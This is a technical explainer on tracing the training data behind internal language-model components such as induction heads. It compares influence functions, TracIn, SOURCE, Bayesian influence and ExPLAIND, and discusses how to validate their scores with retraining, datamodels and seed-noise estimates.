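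Adding the previous-token head's weights to the calculation would recover that head's direct effect on f, since the gradient of f would then include them. It would still miss how the two heads adjust to each other, because they sit in different layers and EK-FAC sets all interactions between layers to zero. EK-FAC therefore leaves out part of the full formula even when the calculation includes every weight in the model.

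The most obvious benefit of counting only some weights is that it takes less compute. Chen and colleagues report that tracing took 384 GPU-hours for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 11.6 hours for the smallest Pythia model, which is about 500 times smaller. A restricted score also connects a training example to a particular part of the network.

Chen and colleagues tested how specific that connection is by taking the 100,000 sequences with the highest scores for one induction head and rescoring them for every other head in the smallest Pythia model. The large scores were concentrated on induction heads, and most other heads scored roughly ten times lower. This makes it unlikely that the method simply picks out texts with large gradients. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the missing indirect effects matter, because each score counts only one head's weights.

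### Query and key weights as one block

Chen and colleagues do model some of the interaction between weights within a head. The query and key matrices determine attention only through a product, because the raw score for an earlier token is the dot product of a vector made with the query matrix and a vector made with the key matrix. If we doubled every query weight and halved every key weight, attention would not change. Weights that can substitute for each other this way should be in the same block of the Hessian, because putting them in separate blocks sets their interaction to zero. In the two-weight example, separating the weights changed the score from +0.33 to −0.50.

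Chen and colleagues therefore stack the two matrices into one and apply EK-FAC to it. In the smallest Pythia model, the query and key matrices of each head are both 32 by 128, so the stacked matrix is 64 by 128. Both parts receive the same input, so they share one 128-by-128 matrix A. The matrix S is 64 by 64, and its off-diagonal blocks record how the query gradients vary with the key gradients.

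They stacked the query and key matrices because K-FAC assumes a layer that applies one matrix of trainable weights to its input, and stacking preserves that form. They also considered multiplying the matrices together, since attention depends only on their product, but the product doesn't fit that assumption.

The stacked version probably captures only part of the interaction. S pairs the query and key gradients at the same token, whereas attention usually multiplies the query of one token by the key of an earlier one. EK-FAC's measured curvatures may capture some of the interaction across positions, but EK-FAC measures them along directions that come from A and S.

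For induction heads, the value and output matrices count as well, and each gets a block of its own. The final score is a sum:

I_induction = I_query-key + I_value + I_output

Chen and colleagues argue that the joint block already contains the strongest interaction and that the others are negligible. This is hard to accept without a test, because the value and output matrices also multiply each other, and doubling one while halving the other would leave the head's output unchanged too. Their other argument, that the two matrices receive different inputs, is more convincing as an explanation of why the stacking trick doesn't work here. The value matrix acts on individual tokens and the output matrix acts on mixtures formed by attention, so no single A would describe both.

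A test looks feasible in the smallest model, where one head's four matrices contain 16,384 weights and their full Hessian has about 270 million entries, which takes up roughly a gigabyte. Comparing scores from that matrix with the summed scores from the three blocks would show how much treating the blocks separately changes the ranking.

### Influence by layer

Grosse and colleagues traced model outputs to training data, counting only the weights in the neuron layers. They chose these layers because they contain most of a transformer's weights and because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They accepted that this probably missed some influence through attention. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each score was a sum with one term per layer, and they could see how much each layer contributed.

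"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examined 50 prompts with completions in a model with 52 billion weights, taking the 500 training sequences with the highest influence scores for each. On average, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed about equally to the influence, but the split was much less even for individual prompts. Most of the influence came through the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and it came mainly through the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

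They then reranked the 10,000 most influential sequences, counting only a third of the layers at a time. One prompt was "Inflation is often measured using", with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the upper third explained India's consumer price index, and the top sequence for the lower third reported monthly figures from the American one. The top sequence for the middle third discussed other economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, without mentioning the index.

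The same output from the same model thus seems to have a different source depending on which weights are counted. Many earlier studies counted only the final layer to save time, so they would have favoured texts that share words with the output and missed texts related to it by topic.

The individual terms are harder to interpret than they look. With the full Hessian, a score doesn't divide neatly by layer. In the two-weight example, the +0.33 is the sum of two terms:

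- −0.67, from the first weight's entries in both gradients;
- +1.00, from the first weight's entry in the gradient of f and the second weight's entry in the training gradient.

The second term can't be assigned to either weight alone. EK-FAC assumes terms like this are zero, so the clean division by layer is partly a result of the approximation. A layer's term still estimates how f would change if only that layer could respond to the example.

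In *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the AI company Anthropic summarizes the study and suggests that locating influence in this way could eventually identify the neurons and circuits behind a pattern of generalization. Chen and colleagues work toward the same goal but start with a known head. This removes one ambiguity in the layer results, where a large term for the middle layers doesn't show what those layers do with the change. It doesn't address the omitted interactions, which could matter more here because one head is a much smaller part of the network than a third of its layers.

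### When the model is not at a minimum

The derivation began with weights that minimise the training loss, but large networks don't reach such a point because developers stop training earlier to save money and avoid overfitting. Training for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because a network with more weights than the data can determine may have many equally good minima, in which case H has no inverse.

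Away from a minimum, H can also have negative curvature, and the formula can then predict changes in the wrong direction. For a single weight with a curvature of −2 and an example gradient of 1, it predicts that counting the example more heavily would increase the weight at a rate of 0.5, which would raise the loss on that same example.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for their poor results: uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, error in approximating the inverse Hessian, and the fact that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior. The third would remain a problem even with perfect convergence. Using a component as the target reduces this problem, because f can measure what a head does, though not how much the head matters to the output.

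The two main responses to the missing minimum both keep a version of the formula but change what it measures.

Bae and colleagues gave the first in 2022. As Grosse and colleagues explain it, they start from the weights that training actually produced, θˢ, and consider a new objective:

average distance between the outputs of θ and θˢ on the training data + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

For a language model, the first term works out to a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It holds the new model's predictions close to the old model's predictions, whether or not those were correct. When ε is zero, θˢ minimises this objective automatically, because both distances are zero there. The derivation then goes through as before, with G + λI in place of H:

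I(z, f) = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

G never has negative curvature, so this matrix always has an inverse when λ is positive. Damping also sets the penalty for moving the weights, so the choice of λ affects what the influence function measures.

On this **proximal reading**, the score estimates how f would change if we adjusted the finished model to fit z slightly better while keeping its weights, and its predictions on the training data, close to what they were. Removing z means adjusting the model to fit z slightly worse. Both are edits to a finished model, which is quite different from training one without z.

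The difference is especially important for components. Suppose repetitive files caused an induction head to form early, and ordinary text would then have kept it in place. Editing the finished model to fit one of those files slightly worse might barely affect the head, even if the head would have formed much later without them. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They validated EK-FAC against the solution of the proximal objective but did not examine how well that solution describes training. Agreement in that test is good evidence that EK-FAC solves the local problem, but provides little evidence about where a circuit came from.

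The second reply is a distributional reading from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who want attribution to predict how the distribution of models across random seeds depends on the training data. They show that influence functions arise as a limit of **unrolled differentiation**, which follows an example's effect through training by applying the chain rule to every step in turn. Their argument doesn't require the loss to be convex (to have no separate valleys).

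On the **distributional reading**, the score describes how f would shift across many training runs if z counted slightly more in all of them. Because this reading is about training on different data, it is much closer to the question of where a component came from. But it describes the runs as a group and may be wrong about the particular model a researcher is studying. It also requires an f that means the same thing in every run, so f cannot be the score of one numbered head.

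A researcher can check an influence estimate of a finished model's sensitivity by solving the proximal objective and comparing the result with the estimate. Testing a claim about origins requires retraining the model, preferably with several seeds.

Chen and colleagues make claims about the origins of a head, and they apply the formula while the head is forming. The head is changing quickly then, so the original assumption that the weights are at a minimum is least plausible. The scores still have a meaning under the proximal reading, which works for any set of weights, including those of a half-trained model. A score at such a checkpoint estimates how a small adjustment towards the example would change the head at that moment. Later training may strengthen or undo that change, and a score from a single checkpoint doesn't measure this.

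## Choosing the point in training, and following influence through it

Influence scores depend on the checkpoint the researcher picks. The finished model is often poorly suited to tracing the origin of a component that formed early, even though it is the obvious choice because it is the one people use.

An induction head might put half its attention on the correct token while it is forming and 98% by the end of training. The derivative of that attention with respect to its raw score, A(1−A), would then fall from 0.25 to 0.02. If an XML file helped teach the model to copy recurring tags, the file's gradient would shrink too. The derivative of the loss with respect to the right tag's logit is −0.9 when the model gives that tag a probability of 10%, but only −0.01 when it gives it 99%. A text in which copying leads to the wrong word still has a large gradient at that stage, so a ranking from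 the finished model will tend to favour texts that would change the head now over texts that built it. The inverse Hessian makes up for some of the shrinkage, because curvature also falls as predictions become confident, but it can't show what the file did to the head when it was only half formed.

In small image classifiers, the choice of checkpoint can affect which training images get the highest influence scores. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, deliberately mislabelled 10% of a set of training images and used influence scores to find the mislabelled ones. The top-ranked images included more of the mislabelled deer and frogs at an early checkpoint, and more of the mislabelled trucks at a later one. The researchers think the model probably learned different classes at different times.

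### Picking a formation window

Researchers find the formation window by plotting the component's monitoring metric across saved checkpoints. For an induction head, the curve is typically flat, then rises, then levels off, and the window runs from about the start of the rise to the start of the plateau. Chen and colleagues took their candidate sequences from such windows and found that influential text for induction heads is spread evenly over time. This suggests that the head forms in that window because of the model's state, not because unusual data arrived then.

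The detail in the curve depends on how closely the checkpoints are spaced. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow the formation of induction heads, so they trained their own 14-million-weight Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps.

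Choosing where to start the window is harder. The induction score can stay flat while the previous-token head that induction relies on improves, so a window chosen from the induction score alone may leave out text that made induction possible. Plotting the metrics for both heads and starting the window when the first one begins to rise would reduce this risk.

### TracIn: adding up the pushes

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, avoids relying on one checkpoint by adding up what an example did each time training used it. A plain gradient step on example z changes f by about −η∇f·∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. The score is the sum over all the steps t that used z:

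TracIn(z, f) = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's term is divided by b. Garima and colleagues take f to be the loss on a test example and leave out the minus sign, so a positive score means the example lowered that loss.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that influence functions compare two training sets, while TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows how the model changed during training. The difference matters for duplicates. If a training set contains fifty copies of a licence text, deleting one probably changes nothing, so each copy's leave-one-out score would be close to zero. TracIn gives each copy a share of their combined influence.

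If training used one example per step, and each example's share were the exact change in f during its steps, the shares would add up to the total change in f over training. The gradient formula approximates those exact changes well when the steps are small. On a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each step.

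Nobody stores a large model at every step, so the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints and assumes that training visited each example once between consecutive checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that this may make the scores less accurate. For the digit classifier, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. Using more checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling fast. For a component, it would make sense to choose checkpoints from periods when the monitoring metric is rising fast.

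Adding everything into one number also has a drawback. In the invented example below, f is an induction head's copying score, the model has two weights, and there are two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient of f | Gradient of the loss on z | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | +0.30 |
| Late | 0.05 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | −0.30 |

The total is zero. Another text that contributed +0.01 at each checkpoint would get +0.02 and rank above z, although z strengthened the head thirty times as much early on. Something like this could easily happen if z is a document that repeats most of its phrases exactly but varies a few. Early in training, copying would improve the model's predictions for most of the document, so z would strengthen the head. Later, the model would copy well and its remaining errors would be mostly where the document's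 wording changes, so training on z would weaken the head.

Lee and colleagues raise this problem for all methods that sum over training. They accept that the sum may still be right about an example's cumulative effect, but it can hide the example's effect at a particular stage of training. Researchers using TracIn can report the terms separately instead, which takes no extra computation because TracIn already computes them that way.

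The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, which scale each weight's step by running averages of its recent gradients. Garima and colleagues expect a similar derivation to work for other optimisers, but it would require the running averages as well as the weights.

### Unrolling: what later training does to a push

TracIn counts every push at full strength, however much training follows it. In reality later updates can shrink a change or enlarge it. If an example displaces the weights by a small amount δ, the next gradient differs by about Hδ from what it would have been, so after the next update the displacement is

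(I − ηH) δ

Unrolled differentiation applies this factor for every later step. If training used z at step k and stopped at step T, the effect on the final f is

−η ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1}) ∇L(z, θₖ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each further training step multiplies the displacement of a single weight by 0.8, so only 1% of it remains after 20 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 98% remains. With a curvature of −0.5, which is possible partway through training, the displacement grows to 2.65 times its original size. In this way, a few early examples could have a large effect on a component that is just starting to form.

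Exact unrolling requires the weights at every training step. Storing them at four bytes per weight for 100,000 steps takes 5.6 terabytes for a 14-million-weight model and 2.8 petabytes for a 7-billion-weight model. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model known to have been unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 weights. The paper introduces SOURCE, an approximation that uses fewer computing resources.

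SOURCE divides training into a few segments and makes three simplifying assumptions within each:

- the average gradient and the average Hessian stay the same throughout the segment;
- the learning rate equals its average over the segment;
- random variation in gradients and Hessians at one step is unrelated to the variation at other steps.

The long product of factors over a segment of K steps then becomes one matrix, S = exp(−ηKH), which gives the part of an earlier change that survives the segment. The pushes that z gives within the segment add up to r = (I − S)H⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient of the loss on z. With three segments and N training examples, the estimated effect of giving z more weight is

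−(1/N) ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁)

The effect of z in the first segment, r₁, must pass through both later segments to reach the final model. The table shows how a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 changes such an effect in directions of different curvature.

| Curvature | Share of an earlier change that survives | Response to a steady push of size 1 in SOURCE | Same response in an undamped influence function |
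|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.5 | 100 |

TracIn, which adds up the pushes, would give 10 in every row. SOURCE therefore behaves like an influence function where the loss is steep and like TracIn where it is nearly flat. The influence function's value of 100 is how far the weight would eventually move, but training stopped long before then. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), which gives a reason to choose that damping value.

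The paper's experiments used six checkpoints for SOURCE, usually grouped into three segments. The researchers retrained classifiers on random halves of the training data and measured how well each method predicted the ranking of the results. On small images of clothing, the rank correlation was 0.46 for SOURCE, 0.30 for influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn. When they trained models for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE was still the best of the three. SOURCE also did well at tracing a model's behavior to the first of two training stages, a task closer to tracing a component that formed early.

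None of these tests involved an internal component, and the largest model had about 120 million weights. The paper also acknowledges that gradients and curvature may change drastically during the pretraining of large transformers, which would violate the first assumption. Such changes are likely in a formation window. Splitting the window itself into several segments should help, but would require more computation.

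SOURCE doesn't automatically solve the problem of the saturated head either, because it takes the gradient of f at the end of training. If the head barely responds to anything by then, every score will be small. A researcher who wants to know what formed the head can treat the end of the formation window as the end of training and unroll to that point. The scores then describe the newly formed head, but don't show whether later data maintained it.

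### Influence that changes during training

Lee and colleagues take a different approach and study the changes in influence themselves. They use the **Bayesian influence function**. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes many noisy gradient steps while a penalty pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. It records the loss on each text and the value of f along the way. The influence is

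BIF(z, f) = −Cov(L(z), f)

where the covariance is over the sampled weights. If f is the loss on another text and the two losses rise and fall together, the score is negative, which means that training on z helps the model predict the other text. The calculation doesn't invert a Hessian and works at any checkpoint. It also needs only the values of f, so in principle it could handle component measures that have no gradient, although Lee and colleagues used losses.

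Their theory comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings fit the data equally well. It describes an abrupt change in training as a transition between two phases. Suppose a share p of the plausible weights belongs to the old phase and 1 − p to the new one. The covariance between the losses on texts i and j is then

average covariance within the phases + p(1 − p) Δᵢ Δⱼ

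where Δ is the difference between a text's mean loss in the old phase and in the new one. Imagine that an induction head lowers the mean loss from 5 to 3 on two repetitive texts. Halfway through the transition, at p = 0.5, the second term is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1.0. When 95% of the weights are still in the old phase, it is only 0.19. Influence should thus peak during the transition, and most strongly for the texts the transition affects most. If the new head instead raises the loss on one of the texts by 0.5, the term is −0.25 at the midpoint, which may be enough to reverse the sign of the influence for a while.

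Real training isn't sampling from a distribution over plausible weights, and Lee and colleagues call this the main gap in the theory. They first tested its predictions on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Bayesian influence, an analytical solution and leave-one-out retraining all gave similar curves. The agreement is a little less impressive because, for the main comparison, the team chose the sampling settings that best matched retraining. But ordinary influence functions with damping, computed at successive points in training, showed the same trend.

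They then removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Both times matched extremes in the measured influence. Removing the dog for the whole run would have mixed these opposite effects.

In the public 14-million-weight Pythia model, influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to strengthen around step 128, kept growing for about 30,000 steps and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and later interfered with each other. In the team's own Pythia run, influence between the repeated halves of random sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, while influence between the unrepeated halves barely changed. The heads' induction scores started to rise slightly earlier. If a component already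 has a good metric, that metric therefore seems to be enough to find the window, and it takes far less computation than measuring influence.

In the experiment most relevant to choosing a window, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-weight transformer for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, quadrupled the loss on induction tokens during one 500-step window. The windows began at every thousandth step from 0 to 5,000. All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

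| Extra weight on induction tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Induction heads form around step 7,000, and the score peaks around step 9,000 |
| Windows starting at 0 and 1,000 | Heads form late or fail to become stable |
| Window starting at 2,000 | Much the same as no extra weight, though the score stays high for longer |
| Windows starting at 3,000 or later | Heads form sooner, in some runs by about step 5,000 |

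The same kind of data helped or hurt depending on when it got extra weight. The model also responded to induction data well before step 7,000, so a window drawn tightly around the visible formation of the heads could have missed the period when that data helped most. This is a reason to start the window early. The experiment used only one initialisation and one data order, so it doesn't show how much the timing varies between runs. It also changed the weight of a whole class of tokens, so it supports claims about timing but doesn't test whether influence scores can identify the right documents.

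### Splitting a prediction completely

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed to account for all of training, so it divides a model's prediction among training examples, weights and training steps at once. Like TracIn, it multiplies the gradient of f by the change an example made to the weights, but it avoids two of TracIn's approximations.

TracIn uses the gradient at a single point, so its estimate is slightly wrong if the gradient changes during the step. ExPLAIND averages the gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after the update. Suppose f = w² and an update moves w from 1 to 0.8. The gradient at the start is 2, which gives an estimated change in f of −0.40. The average gradient is 1.8, which gives the true change of −0.36. If one example contributed −0.3 to the update and another contributed +0.1, their shares of the change in f are −0.54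 and +0.18.

ExPLAIND also accounts for the optimiser used in training, AdamW. AdamW carries part of each gradient over into later steps, scales the step separately for each weight, and shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). Eichin and colleagues assign the carried-over parts to the examples they came from and put weight decay in a separate term. The final prediction equals the initial model's prediction plus the contributions of the examples and weight decay.

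The result is a table with one entry for each combination of step, weight, example and output. A researcher studying a head could add up the entries for that head's weights, over the examples in one training file and the steps in the formation window. The same decomposition works for internal activations, so f can also be one of the component's own activations.

The sum is exact only when it uses the weights and optimiser state at every step, the examples in every batch and an exact average of each gradient. Eichin and colleagues approximate the average with evenly spaced points. With 10 points, their reconstruction of a small transformer matched only 74.8% of the model's answers. With 100 points, the reconstructions of the transformer and two image classifiers matched all of the models' answers.

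ExPLAIND gives an exact account of the training run that happened, but it doesn't predict what would have happened without a given example. Removing the example would have changed the path of the weights, all the later gradients, and how AdamW scaled the steps, and ExPLAIND holds all of these fixed. Eichin and colleagues say that the method isn't designed to give causal explanations. When they tested its data scores against retraining on two image tasks, all the methods did poorly, with ExPLAIND doing about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK.

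Eichin and colleagues had more success explaining when each part of a model learns. In one study, they looked at grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and only much later generalises to new cases. Their transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. By about step 800, it had memorised the training sums, but its accuracy on new sums was still near zero. That accuracy reached 100% by step 1,939. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The influence of the attention and first linear layers peaked next, and the input embeddings became important late. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers built a general representation and that the input and output layers then aligned with it.

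They tested this by copying only the attention and first linear layers of the finished model into a new model whose other weights were random. The new model generalised within 200 training steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase. This is good evidence that these middle layers contain the reusable part of the solution. The experiment didn't remove or replace any training examples, so it doesn't validate the decomposition's claims about training data.

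The second study applied the method to 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, an open multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Eichin and colleagues didn't have the original batches for those steps, so they assembled a batch with the same mix of 35 languages and simulated one update at each checkpoint. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the neuron layers. After that, the attention layers and the middle of the network contributed more.

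The scores reproduced the loss changes from the simulated updates with an average error below 0.01%, but the study didn't reconstruct the thousands of steps the model took between checkpoints. To save computation, it also added up the contributions of all the examples in a batch. It therefore shows roughly which layers were learning at each stage, but not which texts they were learning from.

### Choosing among the methods

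| Method | What must be available besides training data | Cost | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One checkpoint | Curvature once, one gradient per example | How a little more weight on an example would change f at that checkpoint |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | One gradient per example at each checkpoint, no curvature | The sum of an example's immediate pushes on f |
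| Exact unrolling | Weights at every step, data order, optimiser details | A backward calculation through the whole run | An example's effect on the final f in that run |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, learning rates, step counts and, for Adam, optimiser state | About six times an influence function with six checkpoints | The average effect on the final f over different batch orders |
| Bayesian influence over time | Closely spaced checkpoints | Hundreds of sampling steps per checkpoint | When a chosen set of texts affects f most |
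| ExPLAIND | Weights and optimiser state at every step, data order | Very high in full, much lower after summing over examples or skipping steps | How the change that occurred divides among examples, weights and steps |

A faster version of SOURCE averages the weights in each segment, so it needs only one influence calculation per segment. On the clothing images, its correlation with retraining was 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the full version. Bayesian influence needs no upfront computation but a lot for each new query, so it suits small sets of texts. Lee and colleagues used 600 short sequences for their main Pythia measurements, far fewer than a search through a training corpus would need.

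For a component with a clear formation window, the best option for the effort is probably to compute influence functions at several checkpoints inside the window and report each set of scores separately. This avoids cancellation between checkpoints and requires neither the data order nor the optimiser state. SOURCE is better for claims about what survived to the end of training.

Many models are released with only their final weights, which rules out SOURCE and TracIn. In that case, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* suggests influence functions or TRAK. Those scores describe what the finished head is sensitive to rather than what formed it. If the head is saturated, using its raw attention scores as f instead of the attention shares keeps the gradient of f from vanishing, but the gradients of well-learned texts will still be small.

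A component that appeared during fine-tuning is easier to study, since the base model is often public and someone with the fine-tuning data can repeat the run and save checkpoints. For pretraining, the realistic option is to train a smaller model on similar data, as Lee and colleagues did with Pythia. They used the same data as the public model but in a different order and on different hardware, so they treated the result as a different model. A substitute can show when a type of head tends to form and what kind of text helps it form, but it can't identify the documents that formed the head in the released model.

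## Testing the scores before believing them

Researchers check influence scores in four main ways. The easiest is to read the top-ranked examples. A stronger test is to plant examples with a known effect in the training data and check whether they rank near the top. Another, which takes more compute, is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and compare the results with the scores' predictions. The most direct test is to remove or repeat the examples a method selected, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of removing or repeating other examples.

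### Reading the top examples and planting known ones

Reading the top examples can expose a broken method. If the same few documents top the ranking for every head, the scores probably reflect large gradients rather than anything specific to each head. But a plausible list is weak evidence, because a reader can find something in common among almost any set of texts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that discourse structure, document source and shared wording can all drive the same score. If LaTeX files top a head's ranking, for example, reading them won't show whether the repeated commands or the mathematics raised their scores.

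Planting examples in the training data gives researchers a known answer to check the scores against. They can mislabel some images, mix harmful answers into a fine-tuning set or invent facts, then train a model on the result. The weakness of this test is that it assumes the model learned the behavior from the planted examples. Sindlinger and colleagues test that assumption by splitting a corpus into sentences with and without some property, such as a certain grammatical construction. They train one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model assigns a higher probability to the correct version of a test sentence than to the incorrect one, they have reason to expect the removed sentences to get high influence scores.

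Models often learn from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text and found that models still learned the construction from related phrases. A test that counted only exact matches would wrongly penalize an attribution method for ranking those related phrases highly.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

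Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, skipped gradients altogether and learned the effect of the data from retraining. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For a given test image, f was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They then fitted a **datamodel**, which predicts f from nothing but the list of training images a model saw:

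g(S) = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over every image i in S

The weight θᵢ is roughly the average of f over models trained with image i, minus the average over models trained without it. Every model helps estimate the weights for all 50,000 images, so each weight draws on about 150,000 models trained with the image and 150,000 trained without it. The fit also penalises nonzero weights, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for a given prediction.

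On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and average actual outputs was above 0.99. This is surprisingly high for a plain sum, given how nonlinear training is. The datamodels also predicted the effects of deliberate removals. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the set) made the model's answer wrong.

A datamodel's weights describe the effects of examples in training sets half the full size, so they differ somewhat from leave-one-out effects. If an image has one exact duplicate, deleting it from the full set may change nothing, but a random half lacks the duplicate about half the time, and then including the image makes a difference. Datamodels also describe the models a training procedure tends to produce, not one particular model.

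Each classifier took 17 seconds on one GPU, so 300,000 of them took about 1,400 GPU-hours. Nobody could do this for a large language model, but a much smaller number of retrained models is enough to grade a cheaper method. The **linear datamodeling score** (LDS), which arrived with TRAK in 2023, works like this:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. The total is the predicted f, up to a constant.
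3. Train a model on each subset, ideally with several seeds, and record the average f.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over the outputs under study.

Suppose there are four subsets, with predictions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and results 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Subset | Prediction | Result | Rank of prediction | Rank of result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
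| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, and the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Random guessing would score 0.8 or more one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders do. Real tests use more subsets. For instance, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained models from scratch on 100 random halves of the training data.

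The LDS compares only ranks, so it ignores the size of an effect. If the result for D were 600 instead of 0.6, the LDS would still be 0.8. It can also miss some sign errors. Adding the same constant to every example's score raises the total for every half by the same amount, so the ranking of the halves doesn't change. A method could therefore wrongly report that every text strengthened a head and still get a perfect LDS. Checking signs requires comparing particular removals with the model trained on all the data.

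### What a good output score leaves open

Most published LDS results use a model output as f and include most of the model's weights. A good result of that kind doesn't show that scores are accurate in a study that traces one head's attention through its query and key matrices. It also doesn't show that scores from a mid-training checkpoint are accurate if the test used the finished model.

Retraining on random halves of the corpus is also the wrong way to test a claim about origins. Each half contains roughly half of the XML, LaTeX and every other kind of text, so presumably nearly every retrained model would still form induction heads. The LDS would then measure how well a method predicts small differences in the strength of those heads, but not how well it predicts the effect of removing all the repetitive text.

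Adding up scores has a deeper problem. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that different functions of the training subset can have identical individual scores. For example, either of two files might be enough to give a head a strength of 1. If each file is in a random half of the training sets, the head's average strength is 1 with the first file and 0.5 without it, a difference of 0.5. The difference would also be 0.5 if each file independently contributed 0.5 to the head's strength. But deleting one file from the full training set would leave the head's strength unchanged in the first case and halve it in the second.

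A researcher could compute an LDS for a component directly. For induction, f could be the highest copying score of any head in the retrained model, so the researcher wouldn't need to find the same numbered head in every run. With 100 subsets and two seeds each, the test would take 200 training runs, which seems feasible for a model with a few million weights.

### Seed noise and how many runs an effect needs

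Let λ be the variance of f between seeds on the same data, divided by its variance between subsets. Averaging R seeds per subset reduces the noise, and the correlation one measures is about

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated λ from thousands of retrained models in each of three settings. The last column of the table adds an estimate, based on their values, of how many runs with a single typical example, and how many without it, one would need to detect that example's effect.

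| Setting | λ | Share of true correlation, one seed | Share, five seeds | Runs per side for one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained from scratch (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | about 690,000 |
| BERT fine-tuned to match questions with answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | about 38,000 |
| GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | about 7,300 |

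The run counts come from a standard rule. If the seeds have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference is Δ, then an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n = 16 (σ/Δ)² runs with the change, and as many without it

An effect as large as the seed noise needs 16 runs per side, one half as large needs 64, and one a hundredth as large needs 160,000. For the table, we assume that the examples' effects are additive and average about zero. The total effect of a random half of N examples then varies by about √N/2 times the typical effect, which gives Δ in terms of λ. A training set of 50,000 examples therefore needs far more runs than WikiText-2, which has 4,656 chunks. The examples with the largest effects need fewer runs.

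Both language models started from a pretrained checkpoint that all their runs shared, which probably kept λ low. Components that form during pretraining are closer to the case of the image classifier, which began from random weights. Using the same seed with and without the example can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the noise cancels. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the number falls by a factor of ten. But small changes tend to grow over a long training run, so the correlation may not last.

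Removing many examples at once helps much more. If a hundred files each change a head's score by 0.0001 and the effects add up, removing all of them changes it by 0.01. With a seed standard deviation of 0.02, the number of runs needed per side then falls from 640,000 to 64. So a claim about a large set of documents in a pretraining corpus can often be tested, but a claim about a single document usually can't.

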